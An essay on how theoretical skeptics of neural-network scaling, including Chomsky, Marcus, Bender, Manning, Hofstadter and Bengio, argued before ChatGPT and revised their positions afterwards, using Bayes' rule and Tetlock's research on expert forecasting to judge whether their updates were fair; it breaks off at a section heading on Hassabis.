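# How theoretical skeptics of neural scaling revised their positions after ChatGPT

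## What the skeptics argued before ChatGPT

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, though the term is also used for chatbots and other systems built on such networks. Before 2022, a good many linguists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers doubted that these networks would become very capable. Some held that a network could not learn grammar from text, others that it could not reason, or that the words it produced would have no meaning for it. They argued from theories of language and mind, several of them decades older than the networks. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the rapid progress that followed, gave the skeptics a great deal of new evidence to address. Some conceded, while others redefined the disputed ability, changed their objection, or took the success as support for their own view.

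To train the network, engineers use software to cut a large body of text into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless, but they become very good after billions of adjustments. The procedure makes no explicit reference to nouns, clauses or facts. Even the tokens don't always correspond to linguistic units. For example, GPT-4 receives the word "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). To make a chatbot, developers usually add a stage in which people rank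 alternative answers, and use those rankings to guide further training.

Scaling means improving a neural network by increasing its size, training data and computation, with little change to its design. By 2023 large models had between ten billion and a trillion parameters, and Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for scaling in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually outperform, by a wide margin, methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. If Sutton is right, a researcher who writes grammar into a system is mostly wasting effort, because a larger model will learn the grammar anyway.

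Theoretical skeptics doubted scaling because of a theory of language, mind or learning, not only because of test results. A failure on a test may not recur in the next model. GPT-3, for example, was poor at arithmetic with long numbers, partly because its software passed "940" to the network whole but split "941" into "9" and "41". A theory gives a reason to expect a failure to survive any increase in size, so the failure's disappearance would be evidence against the theory.

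Millière and Buckner criticize what they call the "Redescription Fallacy", the inference that a language model cannot have some ability because it is only predicting tokens or only doing linear algebra. One could argue in the same way that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The inference needs a further premise that explains why a system of that description could not have the ability. The skeptics discussed below tried to supply one.

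### Grammar, symbols and grounding

Noam Chomsky's argument starts from children. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who had heard only short questions might suppose that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would give "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children do not seem to make that mistake, and Chomsky held that they hear too few sentences that would rule it out. The knowledge must therefore be innate, in the form of a "universal grammar" whose settings a little experience can fix. Millière and Buckner separate two claims that people often run together here. The modest claim is that the speech children actually hear would not be enough without innate knowledge. The strong claim is that no amount of linguistic data would be enough on its own. Only the strong claim tells against a network that trains on trillions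 of words, since children hear orders of magnitude fewer. Generative linguists, the school that Chomsky founded, hold it less often than they once did, though a popular 2021 textbook still carries it. (Chomsky's later complaint, that language models could equally well learn languages impossible for humans, is a separate objection.)

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized an earlier generation of neural networks. They argued mainly from systematicity: a mind able to think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". If thinking consists in combining discrete symbols by rules, this is expected, because the two thoughts use the same symbols and the same rule. A network has patterns of activation instead, and nothing in its basic design guarantees that a network capable of one pattern will be capable of the other. So, they argued, either networks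 fail to explain systematic thought, or they succeed by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbols explain the thought. Awkwardly, someone who accepts both halves of this dilemma can keep their position whether a network succeeds or fails. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the argument to learning. In the late 1990s, Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, showed them only even ones, and found that they did not extend the rule to odd numbers, which people do immediately. Marcus wanted to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, and was still arguing for this in the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

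According to the argument about meaning, a machine can produce fluent language without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, using a rule book to respond to Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside see a perfect conversation, yet nobody in the room understands a word of it. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), like many earlier replies, points out that this does not follow, because the person's lack of understanding does not show that the whole system lacks it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the machine's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. *An Essay concerning machine understanding*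 (2024) applies the same comparison to language models. The dictionary lacks grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which people know from dealing with chairs rather than from reading about them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models, using a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus. They wrote that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning", where meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them.

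### "Impossible", "not by this design", "not soon"

The skeptics' claims differ a good deal in strength, though people tend to remember them as a single prediction that language models would fail. The strong claim about grammar is that a network with no built-in grammar cannot master syntax, and anyone could disprove it by finding a network that has. Searle's claim is also absolute, but it is almost impossible to disprove, because his thought experiment stipulates flawless conversation at the outset and so no chatbot could count against it by conversing well. Bender and Koller's claim is just as absolute about text, but it leaves open what a system might learn if it also had images or a body.

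Harnad left open the possibility that machines could mean something. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's argument targeted both neural networks and symbolic programs, while Harnad's targeted only symbolic programs. Harnad proposed a hybrid of the two. Networks would connect a basic set of names to objects by learning to sort sensory input into categories. A symbolic system would then combine those names, which, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad thought networks could not do alone. This is a "not by this design" claim, and it puts Harnad close to Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus on what was missing. Such claims are reasonable but hard to pin down, because almost any later improvement can be called a new design unless the skeptic says beforehand which changes would count as one.

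Other skeptics came closer to saying "not soon". Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, gave the 2015 presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. He published part of it that December in an essay that *Nautilus* reprinted as *Last Words* (2017). Researchers in deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, were turning their attention to language. Yann LeCun of Facebook called language understanding the next big step, and Geoffrey Hinton hoped to see, within five years, a system that could watch a video and tell its story. Manning advised his colleagues not to panic. Deep learning had quickly cut errors in speech and object recognition by a quarter or a half, but the gains in higher-level language processing were "more modest", and he thought it "could easily turn out" that they would stay so.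 He suggested that dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing. In any case, he argued, the problems of the domain "will not go away", and people in linguistics would design whatever solved them.

Where Manning stopped is as interesting as what Manning doubted. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan had given two reasons for skepticism in 2014: results in language were weaker than in vision, and coupling huge amounts of data to a black-box learner did not look like the way to go. Manning accepted the point about results and was "much less convinced" by the point of principle. There was some theory in the essay (Manning wanted networks that build the meaning of a sentence out of the meanings of its parts, since understanding a new sentence depends on doing so), but most of the doubt was a hedged reading of the evidence in 2015, and better results could overturn it without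 damage to any theory of language. The unhedged part, about who would do the designing, has aged worse. By 2022 the most-cited systems owed little more to cognitive science than rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, in the judgment of Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*

### What the field believed in mid-2022

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) on such questions from May to June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT was released. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, researchers with at least two recent papers at ACL venues. The results cover only those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Respondents rated each statement on a four-point scale from agree to disagree, then predicted what share of the target group would agree.

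| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques, with resources possible this century, will suffice for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Explicit linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 12 to 19 points too low |
| Strong built-in biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 12 to 19 points too low |
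| A model trained only on text could, in some non-trivial sense, understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

Most researchers in the field thus doubted scaling, but they did not realize how many of their colleagues did too. Respondents thought the field was about evenly split on the scaling statement, which five in six of them rejected. This gap of thirty points between predicted and actual agreement was the largest in the survey. Respondents were split on whether text alone could yield understanding, and they knew they were.

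To agree with the scaling statement, however, respondents had to believe that existing techniques would solve *any* important problem, whereas they could agree with the statements about structure and built-in biases if they thought these would be needed for *some*. A respondent could therefore reject the scaling statement and still have expected something like GPT-4. Indeed, 57% agreed that recent large-scale systems were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. And since 83% rejected the scaling statement but only half thought linguistic structure necessary, at least about a third of respondents doubted scaling without thinking that linguistic structure was needed. The theories described above had a large following, but they do not account for all of the skepticism.

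The sample skewed toward Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, and toward academics, who made up 73% of respondents. The American skew probably made the field look more optimistic about language models' capacity to understand than it was, since 61% of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. Respondents who denied that text-only models could understand language were also more likely to think linguistic structure was necessary, with a correlation of 0.38, though Michael and colleagues warn against using this correlation to sort individuals into two camps.

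### From GPT-3 to the mathematics of 2026

The systems and results that the skeptics had to reckon with came in this order.

- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, which could pick up a new task, such as translation, from a few examples in its prompt. Smaller models mostly could not. Researchers had earlier cited the weakness of machine learning at this kind of task as a sign that human learning works differently, as Millière and Buckner recall.
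- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Training on human rankings had made it able to follow a plain instruction without examples.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored between the 80th and 99th percentiles on graduate admissions tests such as the GRE and the LSAT.
- September 2024: OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a language model further trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before answering.
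- 2025: Companies began to sell language models as agents, which run programs, read the results and carry on over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent for programming, appeared in February.
- September 2026: OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger one in November, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).
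- October 2026: OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.
- November 20, 2026: Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It took months of expert guidance and ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, with an eye to the critics' best-known phrase, headed a blog post "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis".
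- November 23, 2026: Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s known as VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson explains the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026): computing the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size, whereas the determinant needs only polynomially many. Also that day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades, for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

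## What it takes to update a theory

Updating means changing one's confidence in a theory by as much as the evidence warrants, given what the theory had led one to expect. How much a skeptic should have updated after results like these therefore depends on what the skeptic had expected beforehand. The same result can be a good reason for one person to change their mind a lot and no reason for another to change it at all.

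Bayes' rule gives how much new evidence should change a person's confidence in a theory. Suppose a theorist is 80% confident that neural networks are the wrong kind of system for some task, and gives the remaining 20% to a rival theory that networks can learn the task from enough data. The theorist thinks a network has a 5% chance of doing the task well within ten years if the first theory is right, and a 60% chance if the rival is right. If a network does the task well within that time, the theorist's confidence in the first theory should fall from 80% to 25%.

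Imagine a thousand cases like this one. The theory is right in 800 of them, and in 5% of those, or 40, a network succeeds anyway. The rival is right in the other 200, and in 60% of those, or 120, a network succeeds. That makes 160 successes, of which only 40 come from cases where the theory is right. The theorist's confidence should fall from 80% to 25%:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%

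The calculation is quicker with odds. The theorist started at 4 to 1 in favor of the theory. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the theory divided by its probability under the rival, here 5% over 60%, or one twelfth. Multiplying 4 by one twelfth gives odds of 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%, as before.

The likelihood ratio determines how much the odds should change. If an achievement was equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and nobody's confidence should change, however impressive the achievement is. The final confidence also depends on the starting point. A colleague who initially gave the same theory only 20%, and agreed about the 5% and the 60%, should now give it 2%. Both people have updated correctly and they still disagree, so continued disagreement is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. A theory at 25% has not been refuted either,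 since plenty of worthwhile research starts from ideas with worse odds.

### How experts update in practice

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in the question in the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power in the Soviet Union, which later collapsed. Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that advisers on the American left had been sure that Reagan was dangerous, while those on the right had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both camps explained their mistakes away. Tetlock then collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The best-known finding is that the experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

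In a less famous part of the book, Tetlock tested whether experts change their minds by the right amount. Before the outcome, he asked them for the numbers used in Bayes' rule: how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Tetlock called these "reputational bets", because an expert who states them has said in advance how much a surprise should lower their confidence. Once the outcome was known, he asked how confident the experts now were and compared the change with the one implied by their earlier numbers. Few experts think this way unprompted. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they nearly always worked out the odds of an event by assuming their own interpretation of the world was correct.

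Tetlock sorted the experts along Isaiah Berlin's scale from hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, to foxes, who know many smaller things and distrust grand theories. When an outcome went against them, foxes lowered their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. The imaginary theorist, who should have dropped 55 points, would have ended near 48% confidence in the failed theory by updating like the average fox, and near 70% by updating like the average hedgehog. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

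LeCompte reports, in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book that is also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that when their forecasts were right, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs moved 80%. Foxes were therefore about equally slow to update after successes and failures, while hedgehogs updated much more readily after successes. Suppose the theorist's failed forecast is followed by a success of the same weight, twelve times likelier under the theory than under the rival. A perfect updater goes from 80% to 25% and back to 80%. At the average rates, a fox would finish at about 74% and a hedgehog at about 91%, eleven points more confident than at the start.

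These are averages for political experts answering a survey, often off the top of their heads, and the prescribed amount is only as good as the conditional probabilities they supplied. I would not apply the percentages to linguists or computer scientists. The asymmetry is more useful, but it is not obvious which side of the dispute over scaling it applies to more, because innate grammar and the belief that more computation beats everything else are both single big ideas.

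A theorist can also update too far. Dropping to 5% would have meant treating the achievement as 76 times likelier under the rival, when the theorist's own estimate was 12 times. People easily make this mistake by counting one piece of evidence several times, for example by treating a single new model's success on ten similar tests as ten independent surprises. Foxes are prone to a related error. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, he had them give a probability to each of many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but according to Collins's figures the total averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had imagined it. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 did not fix the problem, and the foxes' accuracy fell to that of the hedgehogs.

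### Belief-system defences

Experts whose forecasts had failed seldom simply said they had been wrong. Instead, they used what Tetlock calls belief-system defences, arguments that protect a theory after its forecast fails. LeCompte lists seven, including bad luck, an outside shock and the claim that politics is hopelessly unpredictable. According to Collins, forecasters who had begun by thinking they were good at forecasting sounded by the end as if they thought it worthless. Four of the seven defences matter most for the dispute over language models.

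In the "off on timing" defence, the expert says the forecast was right but early. That may be true, since a real trend can be slow. But Tetlock's hedgehogs held opposed ideologies, so they could not all have been right about where the world was heading in the long run. If the forecast had no date, the expert can use this defence indefinitely.

Experts who used the "almost right" defense argued that the event they predicted had nearly happened, so its failure to happen should count for little. But they almost never made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had nearly come true.

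An expert whose prediction failed may reply that its conditions were not met. For example, the expert predicted what would follow if a government adopted some policy, and the government adopted a different one. This is a good reply if the expert stated the condition beforehand, but it is hard to tell from an excuse if the expert added the condition only after the prediction failed.

An expert using the "right mistake" defense admits the error but says it was the safer one to make, as when someone overestimates a military threat. This defends the decision to sound the alarm, but the expert's probability estimate was still too high.

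Tetlock examined the "almost right" defense more closely in a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", which contains two studies of professional observers of world politics. The first asked experts whether small changes might have altered the course of history. They tended to reject the possibility when it would have undermined a theory they favored. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace, for instance, has a motive to deny that the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war. The second study asked experts about their own failed forecasts, and here they tended to accept that what they predicted had nearly happened. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power were especially ready to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on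 a measure of the need for closure and simplicity.

Neither result would prove much alone. A person who knows of many near-disasters has good reason to think deterrence fragile, so it is rational for beliefs about theory and history to line up. Among 36 forecasters whom Tetlock questioned in 1997, they were very strongly correlated (0.79 in absolute value). The 1998 studies also found that experts judged close calls that threatened their theory more strictly than close calls that rescued it.

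One way to test an "almost right" defence is to rescore the forecasts as if the near miss had happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, did this with forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that came due by 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had forecast more accurately than other well-educated forecasters, and their advantage grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists showed no significant advantage on changes to national borders, even when the researchers assumed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded. LeCompte reports a similar result from the earlier book, in which the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only when given implausibly generous credit for near misses.

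### When it is reasonable to hold on

Defending a theory after a failed prediction can be legitimate. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction out of a theory, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, arguing that we can keep any statement if we make large enough changes elsewhere.

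Astronomers have tried to reconcile a theory with conflicting observations by revising another assumption, with mixed results. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and calculated where an unseen one would have to be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and it took Einstein's new theory of gravity to explain the orbit. Both proposals used the same reasoning, so nobody could have told from the logic alone which one was right.

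The skeptics had auxiliary assumptions as well. A linguist who expected networks to fail at syntax relied on both a view of language and a guess about how much text engineers would give the networks. Bayes' rule limits how far the linguist can protect the theory by blaming the guess. Suppose the imaginary theorist's theory rules out the achievement if an auxiliary assumption holds, and that without the assumption the achievement is as likely as under the rival, 60%. For the theorist to have given the achievement a 5% chance under the theory, they must have given the assumption about a 92% chance of being true. After the achievement, they may say that if the theory is right, the assumption must have been false. But their confidence in the theory still falls to 25%, because the 5% already accounted for the chance that the assumption was false.

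If the theorist had been unsure about the assumption and given it only a 50% chance, the achievement would have had a 30% chance under the theory, and confidence in the theory should have fallen only to 67%. A theorist is entitled to this much smaller drop unless they had spent the previous decade telling everyone that the achievement was very unlikely.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested how to judge repairs over a longer period. He described scientists as working within research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists normally adjust the belt when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if its repaired versions predict new things and some of those predictions come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if each repair only accommodates the latest failure. Lakatos accepted that scientists might stay with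 a degenerating programme, since some recover, as long as they were honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic, objected that without a deadline, the standard ruled nothing out, because a degenerating programme might always recover later.

I think Feyerabend was right about the gap, and Tetlock and colleagues offer a sensible way to fill it. Writing about a dispute over whether anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, they noticed that each side could explain away almost any data because neither had said what result would change its mind. They propose that the two camps design a study together and bet on the result. Suppose skeptics see a 10% chance that the study will find a large advantage for expertise, and their opponents see a 50% chance. Finding one should then multiply the odds in the opponents' favor by five, which would move an onlooker from even odds to 83%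 confidence that the opponents are right. Reviewers would then grade each camp on how hard it deflects awkward findings and on how many testable new ideas it produces. A camp that deflects a lot can still get a good grade if its excuses lead to predictions, but it fails if it backs out of a bet without giving a testable reason.

Another argument for holding on to a theory concerns science as a whole. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Tetlock that science may exist only because most scientists are overconfident, since perfectly rational ones would adopt the opinions of the smartest people around them. Neural networks are a fair example, since Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them through long periods when most of the field had given up. But this is an argument about what to work on,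 and a researcher can spend a career on a theory while saying openly that it has a 25% chance of being right.

### Claims without numbers

Almost none of the skeptics described earlier gave probabilities, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were. The blog Slate Star Codex (2016) gives an example of this problem. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts under Sherman Kent reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, he found that they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. The attack did not come, but all of them could have felt vindicated either way.

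How much a theorist should update depends heavily on the probability the theory gave to success. Suppose the imaginary theorist had said only that success was "unlikely" if the theory was right. "Unlikely" could mean any of several probabilities, and with everything else unchanged, these would call for very different updates.

| Chance of the achievement if the theory is right | Where confidence should end up, from 80% |
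|---|---|
| 0% ("impossible") | 0% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 60% (same as under the rival) | 80% |

Vague words do as much harm as vague probabilities. Forecasters sometimes use the clairvoyance test, which treats a question as clear enough if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will a country officially declare that it has nuclear weapons, after a verifiable test explosion?" nearly passes. "Will a neural network understand language?" fails because someone who could see all of 2026 would still have to ask what "understand" meant.

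A claim made without numbers still rules out some probabilities. Bender and Koller's "a priori no way to learn meaning" cannot reasonably mean a 30% chance of learning it, and Manning's "could easily turn out" cannot mean near-certainty. The fair approach is to work out the range of probabilities the words allow, and to blame someone for failing to update only if their view changed too little for every starting probability in that range.

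### Five questions for a change of mind

The following questions can be used to judge how people responded to the evidence, and they apply to advocates of scaling as much as to skeptics. They do not settle who is right about language models, because a person can handle the evidence badly and still hold a true theory.

1. **Did the person state the old claim?** It should be in writing, from before the result, and clear enough that someone could tell whether it had failed. Memory won't do as a substitute: many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Gary Marcus, who has published dated predictions and scored them, is easier to judge than most, and it would be perverse to hold that against Marcus.

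2. **Did the evidence bear on it?** This is the likelihood ratio again. Searle's followers, for instance, owe no change of mind because a chatbot converses well. Emily Bender denies that the phrase "stochastic parrots" expresses a hypothesis at all. If so, no test result can refute it, but then it can't support a forecast of what language models will fail to do either.

3. **Does the person acknowledge the change?** Someone who used to say that networks cannot reason, and now says that they cannot reason dependably, may have a better theory than before. But unless they admit that the old claim failed, they will enter the next argument with their confidence undamaged. As Collins reports Tetlock's point, it is hard to tell people that they got something wrong if they think they got it right.

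4. **Does the new claim forbid anything?** This is what separates Neptune from a mere excuse. The revised theory should name something that a language model will not do, or some pattern in its errors that a rival theory would not lead one to expect, and preferably a date. "Networks succeed only where they have implicitly learned symbols" could meet this standard if its author said how to find the symbols and what would show that there were none.

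5. **Did forecasts or research practice change?** Talk is cheap, and arguing may not change much on its own. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave specialists and skilled generalist forecasters four months and an incentive to persuade each other about threats to humanity, and neither group materially moved the other. A real update shows up in the next forecast. Before the achievement, the imaginary theorist should have given it a 16% chance overall, averaging over both theories. Faced afterwards with a new task of the same difficulty, they should say 46%. If they still say 16%, they have not updated, however gracious the concession. Research practice is weaker evidence, because of the case for keeping unpopular ideas alive, but a linguist who starts running experiments on language models after years of calling them irrelevant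 has probably changed their mind about something.

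## Critics who said they had been wrong

Some critics said publicly that language models had proved them wrong. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), was one of the frankest. He had always held that minds arise from trillions of tiny computations in the brain, so he thought machine intelligence was possible in principle, but he had expected it to be hundreds of years away.

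### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

In a 2022 column for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had made its second trip across Egypt, GPT-3 answered October 2016, and asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He wrote that there were no concepts behind its prose, only a huge amount of absorbed text.

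This evidence was weaker than it looked, because the questions mainly tested whether GPT-3 would challenge a silly premise, and a network trained to continue text may tend to accept the premise it is given. A reader who later tried some of the questions on GPT-4 found that it answered correctly, and suspected that a better prompt would have got correct answers from GPT-3 too. Hofstadter did allow that networks combining language with sight, hearing and action might one day recognize absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades off, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

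A year later, in a podcast interview released in June 2023, he described the trauma of having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He listed the advances that had weakened those beliefs: Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, then programs that beat the best Go players, then machine translation, and finally systems that answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. He now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, though he wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea when.

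Hofstadter mostly revised his views on timing, but he also gave up a belief about how thinking works. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he had argued that a self arises when a system's activity loops back and represents the system itself. A model like GPT-4 passes signals in only one direction, from input to output, each time it produces a token. Hofstadter said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. He said it made no sense to him, "but that just shows that I'm naive".

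Hofstadter conceded more than he had to, because he could have kept his view that deep thought needs loops and corrected only his description of the machine. The model reads each token it has written before producing the next one, so it does have a loop, which runs through the text. Aaronson, in *On overexcitable children*, had told a commenter that March that asking GPT to think step by step forces it to act as a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself. The corrected view would have been a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because it implies that a model will reason better if it writes out its steps before answering, as the reasoning models of 2024 did.

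Hofstadter kept his account of what intelligence is and accepted what it implied about the new systems, though he hated the result. He holds that thinking means finding the essence of a situation, usually by analogy, as when someone hears "I didn't want you to read it anyway" and thinks of sour grapes. In July 2023 he told David Brooks of *The New York Times* that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier and now did it all the time. He had also long held that wherever there is thinking there is some degree of consciousness, so he accepted that it would soon be hard to call such a machine "totally unconscious".

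That same month *The Atlantic* published an essay in which Hofstadter sounded like his old self. GPT-4 had written an explanation, in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the explanation "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), and he thought it an illusion that machines could validly replace human authors. The true story was much more specific. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) reproduces a passage in which he recalls writing a dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise and calling it "Fugue" on a whim. It wasn't a fugue, but the title gave him the idea of writing dialogues that did have the form of a piece by Bach.

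The essay is not necessarily a retraction, because Hofstadter could think an AI system's writing was fake and bad and still expect later systems to soon be smarter than anyone alive. He had already said in the podcast that the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and Brooks's column, which repeated the concession, came out after the essay.

Hofstadter's fear of AI predated ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opened a 2019 book with a prologue called "Terrified", which describes a May 2014 meeting where he told Google researchers how much AI frightened him. His mood therefore changed less in 2023 than his views did. His timeline shrank from centuries to perhaps a decade or two, and he gave up one piece of his theory. The change would have seemed more sudden than it was to anyone who had read only his columns.

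### Shorter timelines, missing pieces

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, but he doubted that existing kinds of neural networks could reason deliberately. Psychologists call fast, intuitive thought "system 1" and slow, deliberate thought "system 2". Bengio's keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2019 was titled "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He thought system 2 would need new methods, and he was trying to invent them.

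Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) describes how he changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and found some incoherent answers that suggested it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, he was less reassured by those failures than impressed by how largely it had mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably just used more computation and more or better data, without fundamentally changing the design. Bengio acknowledged that his own papers were among those that had argued that ingredients were missing.

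In June 2023, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of the time until superhuman AI. He had expected it to take 20 to 100 years, and was now 95% confident it would take 5 to 20. By August he was 90% confident of the same range for human-level AI, and he recalled his earlier estimate slightly differently, as "decades to centuries".

Suppose Bengio's old range, like his new one, was a 95% range, and that the remaining 5% in each was split evenly between earlier and later dates. Then he had given superhuman AI within twenty years a 2.5% chance, and now gave it 97.5%. Moving from odds of 39 to 1 against to 39 to 1 in favor requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,500. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were probably not surprising enough to account for that much. Bengio had other evidence, including the money pouring into the field and his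 own group's two years of work on a method that he thought might close the gap. Even so, the most likely explanation is that one of the two ranges was too narrow, and after the mathematics of 2026, the old one is the better candidate.

Bengio kept more of his theory than a reader would guess from the numbers. In the FAQ he agreed that AI systems were still "missing fundamental pieces", and said his worry did not depend on scaling being enough. He no longer believed that the pieces would take decades to find. He suggested that developers might find them by training the current generative models further to reason better and imagine plans. This fairly describes what OpenAI did with o1 fifteen months later, though an advocate of scaling could also cite o1 as support, since it was still a large network trained with a lot of computation.

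His actions changed along with his forecast. He signed the 2023 open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build AI that does not act as an agent and can help keep other systems safe. Fortune (2025) reported that in October of that year he still predicted that major risks could appear within five to ten years. A researcher has little to gain from saying that his life's work may be dangerous, which makes it easier to believe that he means it.

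### What Hassabis thought a body was for

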